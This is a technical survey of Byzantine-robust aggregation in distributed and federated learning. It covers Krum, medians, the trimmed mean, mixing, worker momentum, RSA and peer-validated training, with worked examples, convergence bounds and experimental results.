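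In the earlier example with five vectors, the honest variance was 0.018. Krum's squared error was about 0.15 times this variance, and the plain mean's squared error was about 450 times it. The mean's error grows without limit as the false vector gets longer, so the mean does not meet the condition for any $\kappa$. The table gives the coefficients that *Fixing by Mixing* proves, with values for 20 nodes.

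| Filter | $\kappa$ | $b = 1$ | $b = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6b}{M-2b}\left(1 + \frac{b}{M-2b}\right)$ | 0.35 | 2.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $4\left(1 + \frac{b}{M-2b}\right)^2$ | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Geometric median | $4\left(1 + \frac{b}{M-2b}\right)^2$ | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Krum (the version that leaves out $b$ vectors) | $6\left(1 + \frac{b}{M-2b}\right)$ | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| Smallest possible | $\frac{b}{M-2b}$ | 0.06 | 0.33 |

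The condition greatly improves on the older analysis of Krum. The honest average equals the true gradient in expectation, so the condition implies that Krum's expected output lies within $\sqrt\kappa\, s$ of the true gradient. With a fifth of the nodes Byzantine, $\sqrt\kappa$ is about 2.8, whether there are 20 nodes or 200. A batch of 800 samples is then enough in both cases, whereas the older analysis required 9,120 for 20 nodes and 474,000 for 200. Blanchard and colleagues had left open whether their factor could be smaller.

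The trimmed mean's coefficient goes to zero as the share of Byzantine nodes falls, while the other three stay above a positive constant. For example, if 500 honest nodes send −1, another 500 send +1, and one Byzantine node sends +1, the honest average is 0 and the honest variance is 1. Since +1 has a majority of one, both medians and Krum return 1, an error as large as the honest standard deviation. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end and returns about 0.001.

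No filter can have $\kappa$ below $b/(M - 2b)$. Suppose 16 nodes send 0 and 4 send 1, with $b = 4$. If the 16 are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so the filter must return 0. But the honest nodes might instead be the 4 that sent 1 and 12 of those that sent 0. Their average would then be 0.25 and their variance 0.1875, so the ratio of the filter's squared error to the variance would be $0.0625/0.1875 = 1/3$, which equals $b/(M - 2b)$.

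The variance in this condition sums the differences across all $d$ coordinates, so the condition has the weakness in high dimensions that *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* describes.

### From the condition to convergence

Now let $H$ be the set of honest nodes and $F_H$ their average loss on the data they hold. *Fixing by Mixing* assumes that $F_H$ is smooth with constant $L$, and that the honest gradients do not differ too much at any model:

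$$\frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{j \in H} \lVert g_j(w) - \nabla F_H(w) \rVert^2 \le \zeta^2 \quad \text{for all } w.$$

The number $\zeta$ measures how heterogeneous the data are. Let $R^t$ be the filtered gradient in round $t$. By the condition on the filter, its squared error is at most $\kappa \zeta^2$. With step size $\rho = 1/L$, smoothness gives

$$F_H(w^{t+1}) \le F_H(w^t) - \frac{1}{2L} \lVert \nabla F_H(w^t) \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2L} \lVert R^t - \nabla F_H(w^t) \rVert^2.$$

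The loss therefore falls whenever the true gradient is longer than the filter's error. Rearranging this and averaging over $T$ rounds makes the intermediate losses cancel:

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \nabla F_H(w^t) \rVert^2 \le \kappa \zeta^2 + \frac{2L\,(F_H(w^0) - F^*)}{T},$$

where $F^*$ is the lowest possible value of $F_H$. At least one of the models must have a gradient this small. The server cannot tell which one, because it sees only filtered gradients, so it returns the model whose filtered gradient was shortest. For that model the squared gradient is at most

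$$4\kappa\zeta^2 + \frac{4L\,(F_H(w^0) - F^*)}{T}.$$

The proof does not require a convex loss, and it covers every filter in the table. It also gives a convergence rate, which Krum lacked. The part of the bound that depends on the starting point shrinks as $1/T$.

The guarantee concerns the loss on the nodes' own samples, whereas Yin and colleagues bound the distance to the minimiser of the expected loss. The two can be roughly compared when all nodes draw their data from one distribution, because their gradients then differ only by sampling noise and $\zeta^2$ is of order $1/N$. In that case, the trimmed mean leaves a gradient with norm of order $\sqrt{b/M}/\sqrt N$, the order that Xie and colleagues also obtain from bounded variance. Krum and both medians leave a gradient with norm of order $1/\sqrt N$, which a node could achieve by training alone. Yin and colleagues obtain a better rate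 for the median by assuming that the noise is nearly normal, an assumption that the condition with $\kappa$ does not use.

### The error that heterogeneous data make unavoidable

The term $\kappa\zeta^2$ does not shrink with more rounds. Some error of this kind is inevitable because a server cannot distinguish a Byzantine node from an honest one with unusual data.

Suppose 16 of 20 nodes have the loss $\frac12 \lVert w \rVert^2$ and the other 4 have $\frac12 \lVert w - z \rVert^2$ for a fixed vector $z$. If those 4 are Byzantine, the best model for the honest nodes is 0. If they are honest and 4 of the other 16 are Byzantine nodes that behave like the remaining 12, the best model is $z/4$. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must return the same model. The best compromise is $z/8$, which leaves a gradient of norm $\lVert z \rVert/8$ in either case. In the second case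 $\zeta^2 = \frac{3}{16} \lVert z \rVert^2$, so the squared gradient norm is $\zeta^2/12$.

For general $M$ and $b$, the same construction shows that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below

$$\frac14 \cdot \frac{b}{M-2b}\, \zeta^2.$$

The bound applies however the server filters, and it would apply even if the nodes sent their complete loss functions.

The trimmed mean matches this lower bound in its dependence on $b/M$ as long as the Byzantine share stays clearly below one half. Its constant is much larger, however. With 20 nodes and $b = 4$, the trimmed mean guarantees $10.7\,\zeta^2$, which is 128 times the lower bound. Krum and the medians do not match the bound's dependence on $b/M$, since their coefficients stay above a constant when $b/M$ is small.

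### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* repairs this by adding a step before the server filters. For each received vector $x_i$, the server sorts all $M$ vectors by their distance from $x_i$ and averages the nearest $M - b$, including $x_i$ itself, to get $y_i$. It then applies Krum, a median or another filter to $y_1, \dots, y_M$ instead of the original vectors. The server repeats the sorting and averaging for every vector because it has none that it can trust, whereas an honest node in a network could sort the vectors by distance from its own.

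In the example with five vectors, the four nearest to each honest vector, counting itself, are the four honest ones, so mixing turns every honest vector into the honest average, (1.05, 1.01). The false vector (10, −10) becomes (3.33, −1.76). Krum and both medians now return exactly the honest average. In the example with 1,001 nodes, each −1 turns into 0 and each +1 into 0.002. The median still returns the majority's value, but that value is now 0.002 instead of 1.

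The method works because any two sets of $M - b$ vectors out of $M$ differ in at most $b$ members. The vectors averaged around an honest $x_i$ are therefore mostly the honest ones, and any Byzantine vectors among them are no farther from $x_i$ than the honest vectors they displace. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that the variance of the mixed honest vectors, plus the squared shift of their average, is at most $8b/(M-b)$ times the original variance. A filter with coefficient $\kappa$ then has a new coefficient of at most

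$$\frac{8b}{M-b}\,(\kappa + 1).$$

If $\kappa$ is bounded, this is of order $b/M$, which matches the lower bound. With 20 nodes, one of them Byzantine, Krum's coefficient falls from 6.3 to 3.1. With four Byzantine nodes, the new bound is 18, worse than Krum's original 8. The formula improves the guarantee for Krum and the medians only when fewer than about a tenth of the nodes are Byzantine.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) showed large gains well beyond that share. In its experiments, 17 nodes, 4 of them Byzantine, trained a network on very unevenly divided data to recognise handwritten digits. The table gives each method's lowest percentage accuracy over five attacks. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

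| Filter | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |

Bucketing, an earlier method, filters group averages as Chen and colleagues do, but forms the groups at random. This reduces the variance among honest vectors on average over the random groupings, but in an unlucky round it may not reduce it at all. Using groups of two can also double the share of false vectors.

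Mixing did not always improve accuracy. Under one attack, it lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92.0% to 81.3%. Mixing improved the trimmed mean a great deal, even though the trimmed mean's coefficient already has the right order without it. *Fixing by Mixing* suggests that an average-case analysis might explain this gain, since the proofs cover only the worst case.

### Missing the optimum without an attack

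For Krum and the medians, $\kappa$ cannot fall below a constant, and this limit matters even if every node is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that on some simple convex problems with bounded noise, plain averaging converges to the optimum but the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum do not, however many nodes take part. This is compatible with the theorem of Blanchard and colleagues because the theorem assumes a noise condition that fails near the optimum.

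Skewed noise is enough to cause the failure. Suppose a one-parameter gradient takes values above 1 with density $3x^{-4}$. Its mean is 1.5, but its median is about 1.26, because the median gives no extra weight to the rare large values. Collecting more gradients brings the sample median closer to 1.26, so the gap from the mean remains.

Rare classes of data can have the same effect. In a 2021 experiment, Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data where half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to a second, an eighth to a third, and so on. Each of the 16 honest nodes computed its gradient from a single image. Gradients from the same class resemble one another, so the median-based filters and Krum kept returning gradients from the two largest classes. With these filters, the classifier's accuracy stopped at about 75%, the share of the data in those two classes. Accuracy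 was not limited in this way with the trimmed mean or centred clipping.

Larger batches help because they bring the noise closer to a normal distribution, which has the same mean and median. Karimireddy and colleagues consider median-based filters and Krum adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, but advise caution with small batches, unbalanced data and language tasks, where noise often has heavy tails.

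### Small shifts hidden in the noise

An attacker can also exploit noise that would be harmless by itself. In two attacks from 2019, "A Little Is Enough" and inner-product manipulation, the Byzantine nodes send vectors that are closer to the honest average than many honest gradients are. For example, each might send the honest average minus half a standard deviation. A filter that uses only a single round's vectors cannot remove these without also removing many honest ones.

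The attack then shifts the filtered gradient slightly in the same direction every round. The noise in honest gradients changes direction from round to round and largely cancels, but the shift accumulates. For example, the one-parameter loss $\frac{\lambda}{2} w^2$ has gradient $\lambda w$. If the attack adds a constant $e$ to the filtered gradient, gradient descent stops where $\lambda w + e = 0$, at $w = -e/\lambda$ instead of 0. A small shift can therefore move the model farther when the loss is flatter. With $e = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the model ends up at −5.

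Karimireddy and colleagues turn this into a lower bound for all methods that ignore which node sent which vector in earlier rounds. This includes every filter discussed so far. Centred clipping is no exception, even when it starts from the previous round's output, because that output would be the same if the nodes had swapped their vectors. If the loss is strongly convex with constant $\lambda$, there are problems where such a method's expected loss stays above the minimum by an amount of order

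$$\frac{b}{M} \cdot \frac{s^2}{\lambda}.$$

The bound holds after any number of rounds $t$, provided $b$ is at least $4(1 + \log t)$. A server that does not track individual nodes cannot detect that the same few nodes are always on the same side of the average.

### Worker momentum and centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is to let each node average its own gradients over time before it sends anything. Node $j$ keeps a momentum vector, which starts at zero, and sends this vector instead of its latest gradient:

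$$m_j^t = \beta\, m_j^{t-1} + (1 - \beta)\, g_j(w^t), \qquad 0 < \beta < 1.$$

The server filters the momentum vectors and uses the result to take a descent step. With $\beta = 0.9$, each vector is an average over roughly the last ten gradients. If the model moves slowly enough that these gradients have nearly the same mean, the noise variance falls by a factor of $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$, or about 19. A shift of half the old standard deviation is then about 2.2 times the new one, so it stands out. To avoid being filtered out, the Byzantine nodes have to send vectors much closer to the honest average, which do less harm.

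Momentum mixes in gradients from earlier models, so it helps only if the model has not moved far since then. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore tie the two parameters together, with $1 - \beta = 8L\rho$ after the first round, and use smaller steps for longer training. If the filter's expected squared error is at most of order $b/M$ times the squared distance between honest vectors, the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds is of order

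$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{1}{M} + \frac{b}{M}\right)}.$$

This goes to zero, which the lower bound shows is impossible for methods that do not track individual nodes. Adding nodes while keeping the same Byzantine share reduces only the first term in the brackets. A modified momentum that corrects for the age of the gradients improves the dependence on $T$ from $T^{-1/2}$ to $T^{-2/3}$.

Karimireddy and colleagues use centred clipping as the filter. Let $r^2$ bound the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. If at most 10% of the nodes are Byzantine, then after $l$ clipping steps from a reference point $v_0$, the expected squared distance from the honest average is at most

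$$3\left(\frac{9.7\,b}{M}\right)^{l} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_0 - \bar x_H \rVert^2 + 4000\,\frac{b}{M}\, r^2.$$

With a 5% Byzantine share, each step roughly halves the first term. With a 10% share, each step removes only 3% of that term, so many steps may be necessary. A single step is enough if $v_0$ is already about as close to the honest average as the honest vectors are to each other, which is why the previous round's output is a good starting point. One step takes time proportional to $M$, while Krum takes time proportional to $M^2$ because it compares all pairs.

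The constant 4000 makes the bound very weak for a single round. With a Byzantine share of 5%, it allows a squared error of $200\,r^2$. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant. The convergence result still follows because momentum makes $r^2$ shrink as training gets longer. *Fixing by Mixing* shows that any filter with $\kappa$ of order $b/M$ meets the requirement, not only centred clipping. This covers the trimmed mean, as well as Krum or the medians after mixing, for Byzantine shares well above 10%.

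In experiments from 2021 that used 25 nodes and small colour images, momentum generally improved all the filters, and centred clipping did best in almost every test. Under the two hidden-shift attacks, centred clipping came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

All these results on momentum assume that the honest nodes draw from one distribution. *Fixing by Mixing* extends the analysis to heterogeneous data, where the expected variance of the honest momentum vectors is at most

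$$3\,\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\left(1 + \frac{1}{M-b}\right)s^2 + 3\zeta^2.$$

As $\beta$ approaches 1, the sampling noise disappears from this bound and $3\zeta^2$ remains. Averaging over time cannot remove the differences between the nodes' data, because those differences are the same in every round. The expected squared gradient therefore converges to at most $36\,\kappa\zeta^2$, which again matches the order of the lower bound if $\kappa$ is of order $b/M$.

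## Local models at a server and gradients among peers

A trusted server can also filter models, and peers without a server can filter gradients. Whether the honest nodes start each round from the same model matters more than whether there is a server. If they do, filtering models and filtering gradients often give the same result.

### Models that start from the same point

In federated learning, the data stay on workers such as phones, and a server combines their training results. Suppose worker $j$ receives the server's model $w$, takes one step against its own gradient, and returns $w_j = w - \rho\, g_j(w)$. The server filters these models and uses the output as its new model.

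Many screening rules commute with shifts and rescaling. This means that for any number $a$ and any vector $c$,

$$S(a x_1 + c, \dots, a x_M + c) = a\,S(x_1, \dots, x_M) + c.$$

Setting $a = -\rho$ and $c = w$ gives

$$S(w - \rho g_1, \dots, w - \rho g_M) = w - \rho\, S(g_1, \dots, g_M).$$

The left side filters models and the right side filters gradients, so the server gets the same model either way. For example, suppose $w = 2$, $\rho = 0.1$, and the gradients are 1, 2 and 30. The workers return the models 1.9, 1.8 and −1.0, whose median is 1.8. The median gradient is 2, and a step against it also gives $2 - 0.2 = 1.8$.

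Because $a$ is negative, the largest gradient produces the smallest model. This reversal does not affect the median or the trimmed mean, which treat the largest and smallest values alike. Krum, Bulyan and the geometric median compare distances between vectors, and these distances all shrink by the same factor $\rho$. Krum's scores shrink by $\rho^2$, so the same worker still has the lowest score.

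Centred clipping gives the same result on models as on gradients if the reference point $v$ is replaced with $w - \rho v$ and the maximum length $\tau$ with $\rho\tau$. For example, when $\rho = 0.1$, a server that limits gradient differences to 0.5 must limit model differences to 0.05. If it kept the limit at 0.5, each worker could shift the result up to ten times as far.

If every worker takes one local step with the same step size, the convergence proofs for filtering gradients with these rules therefore also apply to a server that filters models.

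### Where the identity fails

The identity does not hold for rules that measure lengths, angles or signs relative to zero. The table shows the server's new model under each of four rules for the example above.

| Rule | Filtering gradients | Filtering models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Median | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Drop the longest vector, average the rest | 1.85 | 0.4 |
| Shorten vectors to length 3, then average | 1.8 | 0.9 |

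Dropping the longest gradient removes the false value, 30, but dropping the longest model removes 1.9, which came from an honest worker. Angles between models are also misleading. Two workers with gradients 1 and −1 would step in opposite directions, but their models, 1.9 and 2.1, have the same sign.

The server can avoid these problems by subtracting $w$ from every model before filtering them. FedRo, an algorithm in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), has each worker send the difference between the server's model and its own, and the server filters these differences.

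Subtraction does not help when the workers start from different models. Suppose three honest workers start at 1.5, 2.0 and 2.6, and all have gradient 1. After a step with $\rho = 0.1$, their models are 1.4, 1.9 and 2.5, which differ by up to 1.1 even though the gradients are identical. A false model anywhere in that range looks ordinary, but moving a model by 1.1 in one step would require changing its gradient by 11. A node in a network faces this problem whenever it filters its neighbours' models.

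### Several local steps

Workers in federated learning often take several local steps before they send anything. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) describes one algorithm in which workers send either a single gradient or the result of several local steps, and notes that sending single gradients requires a very large number of communication rounds. Both options remain in use. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), the workers compute gradients at the model the server has just broadcast, and the server filters those gradients.

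After $K$ local steps, worker $j$ returns

$$w_j^{(K)} = w - \rho \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_j\big(w_j^{(k)}\big), \qquad w_j^{(0)} = w.$$

The sum is a pseudo-gradient, which the server can use in place of a gradient. Filtering the models is still equivalent to filtering the pseudo-gradients, but only the first term in each sum is a gradient at the common model $w$. Each worker computes the later terms at its own model.

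Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, call filtering models "irreconcilably different" from filtering gradients. This is not true for the geometric median, which they use, when workers take only one local step. They filter models partly because workers can then do more computation per message, an advantage that comes from taking additional local steps.

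Like worker momentum, additional local steps can reduce noise because independent errors partly cancel when a worker adds up several gradients. If the model moves little over 16 steps, the noise, relative to the part of the gradient that honest workers share, falls to a quarter of what it is after one step.

However, the average pseudo-gradient may point to the wrong model. Suppose two honest workers have losses $\frac12 w^2$ and $\frac32 (w-1)^2$. Their average loss is lowest at $w = 0.75$. If each takes one step of size 0.1 per round and the server averages their models, the server converges to 0.75. If each takes ten steps, the second worker gets much closer to its own optimum than the first does, and the server converges to about 0.60. No filter can correct this error, since both workers are honest.

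According to *BOBA* (2022), most earlier work on robust filters considered only one local step. *BOBA* introduces a filter for workers whose data contain the classes in different proportions. The filter relies on honest gradients lying near a low-dimensional set. In the experiments, honest pseudo-gradients stayed near such a set after several local steps. This result is encouraging, but it comes from particular training runs and does not establish a convergence guarantee.

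### RSA: workers that keep their own models

Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *RSA*, study a server whose workers never adopt its model. Each worker $j$ keeps its own model $w_j$ from round to round, the server keeps $w_0$, and a penalty draws them together. For the honest workers, the aim is to minimise

$$\sum_{j \in H} \Big( F_j(w_j) + \mu \lVert w_j - w_0 \rVert_1 \Big) + f_0(w_0).$$

Here $H$ is the set of honest workers, $F_j$ is worker $j$'s expected loss, $f_0$ is a regularisation term that keeps the parameters small, and $\mu$ is the weight of the penalty. The norm adds up the absolute differences in all coordinates. An honest worker updates its model by

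$$w_j^{t+1} = w_j^t - \rho(t)\Big( g_j(w_j^t) + \mu\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j^t - w_0^t) \Big),$$

and the server updates its own by

$$w_0^{t+1} = w_0^t - \rho(t)\Big( \nabla f_0(w_0^t) + \mu \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathrm{sign}(w_0^t - z_j^t) \Big).$$

The vector $z_j^t$ is the model that worker $j$ sends, and the sign applies to each coordinate separately. A Byzantine worker can send any $z_j^t$, but it moves each coordinate of the server's model by at most $\rho(t)\mu$ per round, no matter how large the values it sends.

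Without $f_0$, the server would take small steps towards the coordinate-wise median of the received models, where the signs of the differences $w_0 - w_j$ balance. If the workers started each round from $w_0$, each difference would be $\rho g_j$, and the server would only count the signs of the gradients. In RSA, each worker's model also reflects its earlier rounds, so the update does not reduce to counting gradient signs.

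The weight $\mu$ determines whether the honest models agree. Let $w^*$ minimise the honest workers' total loss plus $f_0$. Li and colleagues prove that the penalised problem has its optimum where all honest models equal $w^*$, provided that $\mu$ is at least

$$\mu_0 = \max_{j \in H} \lVert \nabla F_j(w^*) \rVert_\infty,$$

the largest slope of any honest worker's loss in any coordinate at $w^*$. At that point each worker's own data still pull its model away, and a smaller penalty may not hold it there.

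For example, suppose there is no $f_0$ and three honest workers have the losses $\frac12 (w - c_j)^2$ with $c_j$ = 0, 1 and 5. The best common model is 2, where the slopes are 2, 1 and −3, so $\mu_0 = 3$. With $\mu = 3$, all the models settle at 2. With $\mu = 1$, the server and the first two workers settle at 1, while the third worker stays at 4. If a Byzantine worker that always sends a huge number joins when $\mu = 3$, it exerts a constant upward pull of 3, and the honest models settle at 3, where the honest slopes add up to 3 and balance the pull.

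Li and colleagues bound this kind of error for smooth, strongly convex losses. If $\mu \ge \mu_0$ and the step size eventually falls as $1/t$, the expected squared distance from $w^*$, added up over the server and all honest workers, is at most

$$\frac{A}{t} + B\,\mu^2 b^2 d,$$

where $A$ and $B$ do not depend on $t$. The second term remains however long training lasts. Doubling the number of Byzantine workers quadruples it, and for a given $\mu$ the bound does not improve as honest workers join. If $\mu < \mu_0$, the distance between the penalised optimum and $w^*$ adds a further error. Li and colleagues nevertheless recommend a value somewhat below $\mu_0$, which gives up some agreement to limit the attackers' pull.

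The RSA paper also argued that gradient filters fail when data differ between workers. That claim was too strong, since *Fixing by Mixing* later proved guarantees for several such filters, with an error that depends on the heterogeneity $\zeta$. Heterogeneity also affects RSA's bound, because more varied data generally make $\mu_0$ larger.

In experiments from 2018, 20 workers learned to classify handwritten digits, with each digit's images split between two workers. Eight Byzantine workers all sent copies of one honest worker's message. The honest data lacked four digits, so the best possible accuracy was about 60%. RSA came close to this, while Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median failed.

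The theory does not explain this success. Li and colleagues bound how far the penalised loss can exceed its minimum when step sizes fall as $1/\sqrt t$, as they do in the experiments. With 4 Byzantine workers, $\mu = 0.07$ and 7,840 parameters, the part of the bound that never vanishes exceeds 30,000, whereas a model with all parameters at zero has a total loss of only about 37 over the 16 honest workers. Li and colleagues also varied $\mu$ from 0.01 to 0.5 across tests, and an operator facing an unknown attack would not know which value to choose.

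### Peers that share one model

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) filters gradients without a trusted server. All peers start from the same model and apply the same filtered gradient in every round, so their copies stay identical. Every peer can communicate with every other and read the entire training set. This setup suits groups that pool their computers to train on public data, but not owners who keep their data private.

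The peers divide the server's work among themselves. Each peer cuts its gradient into $M$ parts and sends part $i$ to peer $i$. Peer $i$ applies centred clipping to the $M$ versions of that part and sends the result to everyone. Each peer transfers data of order $d + M^2$ per round, where the $M^2$ term comes from short messages used for checking. A single server would transfer data of order $Md$.

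A Byzantine peer can now cheat by sending a false gradient or by returning a false result for the part it filters. To make cheating detectable, each peer first broadcasts a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change) of every part of its gradient. It also broadcasts a hash of its filtered result, so it cannot give different results to different peers unnoticed. The peers sign their messages and ban any peer that broadcasts contradictory ones.

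The peers can test a filtered result without collecting all the gradients. If they repeat centred clipping until it settles, its output $v$ satisfies

$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} (x_j - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_j - v \rVert}\right) = 0,$$

where $x_j$ is peer $j$'s version of the part. With values 1, 2 and 30 and $\tau = 2$, for example, $v$ is 2.5, since the shortened differences are −1.5, −0.5 and 2. After peer $i$ has committed to its result, all peers jointly draw a random direction. Each peer broadcasts the inner product of this direction with its own shortened difference, and the $M$ numbers must add up to zero. If everyone reports correctly, a wrong result has probability zero of passing.

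Byzantine peers can misreport their numbers to cover for one another, so the peers also check computations directly. In every round, they randomly choose $m$ validators and assign each one a peer to check. They generate the random choice together so that no attacker can predict it. Each validator recomputes its assigned peer's gradient from the public data instead of computing a new one. With 16 peers, 7 of them Byzantine, and one validator, an honest validator checks a particular cheater with probability $\frac{1}{16} \cdot \frac{9}{15}$, or 3.75%, in each round.

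If a validator accuses a peer, all the others repeat the calculation and ban whichever of the two was wrong. Some violations are visible to only one peer, such as when another peer fails to send it a part. That peer can then remove the offender, but must leave as well. Each such removal takes out at most one honest peer and at least one Byzantine peer, so a Byzantine minority cannot use it to become a majority.

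### What the checks guarantee

For smooth losses that need not be convex, Gorbunov and colleagues prove that the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen round's model is at most $\varepsilon^2$ after a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{L G}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{L G\, s^2}{M \varepsilon^4} + \frac{M b\, s^2}{m\, \varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $G$ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and $s^2$ describes the noise in one honest gradient. The first two terms are what plain averaging needs without Byzantine peers, and the attack adds the third.

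The third term follows from the bans. A Byzantine peer can cheat in about $M/m$ rounds on average before an honest validator catches it, so there are at most about $bM/m$ attacked rounds. All peers also recompute a filtered part if more than half of them report that it is too far from their own version, which limits the expected squared error in an attacked round to at most a constant times $s^2$. Over a long enough run, these errors have little effect on the average.

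Training can therefore reach any desired accuracy, which Karimireddy and colleagues showed is impossible for filters that do not track individual nodes. The data must be public because a validator cannot recompute a gradient from data it cannot read. Private data that differ between peers would also bring back the unavoidable error from heterogeneity.

When the number of attackers in each round is unknown, the proof of this guarantee sets $\tau = \infty$, which turns centred clipping into plain averaging. The protection then comes entirely from the checks and bans. If the peers knew the number of attackers in each round, they could set $\tau$ accordingly, and the third term would lose its factor $M$.

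The effect of the attack also becomes negligible only at high accuracy. Ignoring constants, the third term is smaller than the second when $\varepsilon^2 < LGm/(M^2 b)$. With 100 peers, 9 of them Byzantine, one validator and $LG = 1$, $\varepsilon$ must be below about 0.003.

The theorem allows at most $0.1(M - m)$ Byzantine peers, which is one peer in a group of 16 with one validator. The 2022 experiments far exceeded this limit: 7 of the 16 peers training an image classifier were Byzantine. The peers usually banned all the attackers within 150 steps after the attack began. With strong clipping, one validator was enough for recovery from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two. So clipping was useful in practice while the attackers were still present, although the main proof does not use it.

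### A large training run with untrusted peers

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes how peers who could join over the internet without permission trained a language model with 72 billion parameters. In each round, the peers send pseudo-gradients, and a validator chooses which pseudo-gradients count. The system depends on the validator's choices, whereas Gorbunov and colleagues trust no particular peer.

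The scoring method comes from *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025). The validator takes a small trial step along one peer's pseudo-gradient and measures how much the loss falls on a random sample of the training data and on the data assigned to that peer. A peer that has done its work should reduce the loss more on its own data, so the validator gives it a negative score if the loss falls more on the random sample. This helps expose peers that copy other peers' pseudo-gradients instead of training. Because trial steps take a lot of computation, the validator tests only a few peers this way in each round, runs quick checks on the rest, and keeps a running ranking.

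The accepted pseudo-gradients are then scaled relative to their median norm, so that no single peer can dominate by sending a large vector. This rule measures length from zero, which makes sense for pseudo-gradients but not for whole models. It does not constrain direction, so only the validator's scores can keep out vectors that point the wrong way. If 16 honest peers send $x$ and 4 Byzantine ones send $-x$, all the norms are equal and the average is $0.6x$. The honest vectors have zero variance here, so scaling followed by averaging does not meet the condition from *Fixing by Mixing* for any $\kappa$.

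## Trimmed mean of single numbers in a network

The first proofs of consensus under parameter screening were for models with a single parameter, whose values a node can sort. ByRDiE and BRIDGE later extended the method to vectors.

In the algorithm that Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Fault-Tolerant Distributed Optimization (Part IV)*, analyse, each honest node trims its neighbours' models, averages the rest with its own, and takes a gradient step:

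$$w_j^{t+1} = \Pi\left(\frac{1}{|\mathcal N_j| + 1 - 2b}\Big(w_j^t + \sum_{i \in \mathcal K_j^t} w_i^t\Big) - \rho(t)\, g_j(w_j^t)\right).$$

Here $\mathcal K_j^t$ is the set of neighbours whose models remain after trimming, and $\Pi$ moves the result into an allowed interval if it falls outside. The node never drops its own model.

Sundaram and Gharesifard study a version that trims a little less, in which a node drops at most $b$ values above its own and at most $b$ below. If a node holds 3 and receives 4, 5, 6 and 7 with $b = 1$, it drops only the 7, while Su and Vaidya's rule also drops the 4.

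### Replacing false values by honest ones

Let $b = 1$, and suppose a node holds 3 and receives 1, 4 and 6 from honest neighbours and a false 5. It drops 1 and 6 and moves to $(3 + 4 + 5)/3 = 4$ before its gradient step. The false value has survived, but it lies between two honest ones, and $5 = 0.2 \cdot 1 + 0.8 \cdot 6$. Therefore

$$4 = \tfrac13 \cdot 3 + \tfrac13 \cdot 4 + \tfrac{0.2}{3} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{0.8}{3} \cdot 6.$$

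The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and every value on the right is honest.

The same replacement works in general. If $k$ false values survive, at most $b - k$ false values are among those dropped, so the $b$ values dropped at each end include at least $k$ honest ones. Each surviving false value can therefore be paired with one honest value from each end, and its weight split between those two. This replacement is used only in the proof. The nodes do not perform it, since they do not know which values are false.

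Filtering alone therefore cannot move an honest model outside the range of the honest models. The attacker also cannot cut a node off from all its honest neighbours, because in each pair one honest value receives at least half of the false value's weight. Sundaram and Gharesifard use this bound to show that at least $|\mathcal N_j| - 2b$ honest neighbours each receive at least half the smallest weight the algorithm gives to any surviving value.

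### How the honest models come together

In a network of four nodes that all exchange values, with $b = 1$, the honest nodes A, B and C hold 0, 6 and 12, and D is Byzantine. Without gradient steps, each honest node receives three values, drops the largest and the smallest, and moves halfway towards the remaining one. Whatever D sends, the value left for A is at least 6 and the value left for C is at most 6. All three honest models therefore end the round between 3 and 9, and the spread of the honest values shrinks by at least half in every round.

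Suppose D always sends a very low number. Each honest node drops that number and the highest value it receives. The table shows the weights of the three starting models in each node's current model.

| Round | A and B: weights of A, B, C | C: weights of A, B, C | Models of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½, ½, 0 | ½, 0, ½ | 3, 3, 6 |
| 2 | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ¼, ¼ | 3, 3, 4.5 |
| 3 | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ⅜, ⅛ | 3, 3, 3.75 |
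| Limit | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | 3, 3, 3 |

The nodes agree because their weights become the same. To prove this in general, stack the honest models in a vector $\mathbf w^t$ and their gradients in $\mathbf g^t$. After the replacement of false values, the filter acts as a matrix $Q^t$ with non-negative entries and rows that sum to one. Leaving aside the allowed interval,

$$\mathbf w^{t+1} = Q^t \mathbf w^t - \rho(t)\,\mathbf g^t = Q^t \cdots Q^0\, \mathbf w^0 - \sum_{r=0}^{t} \rho(r)\, Q^t \cdots Q^{r+1}\, \mathbf g^r,$$

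where the last gradient has no matrix in front of it.

If the network satisfies the condition below, the rows of the product $Q^t \cdots Q^r$ approach one another geometrically as $t$ grows. All honest nodes then give an old gradient nearly the same weight, so they differ mainly because of recent gradients. The effect of recent gradients shrinks with the step size, so the honest spread goes to zero as the step size does.

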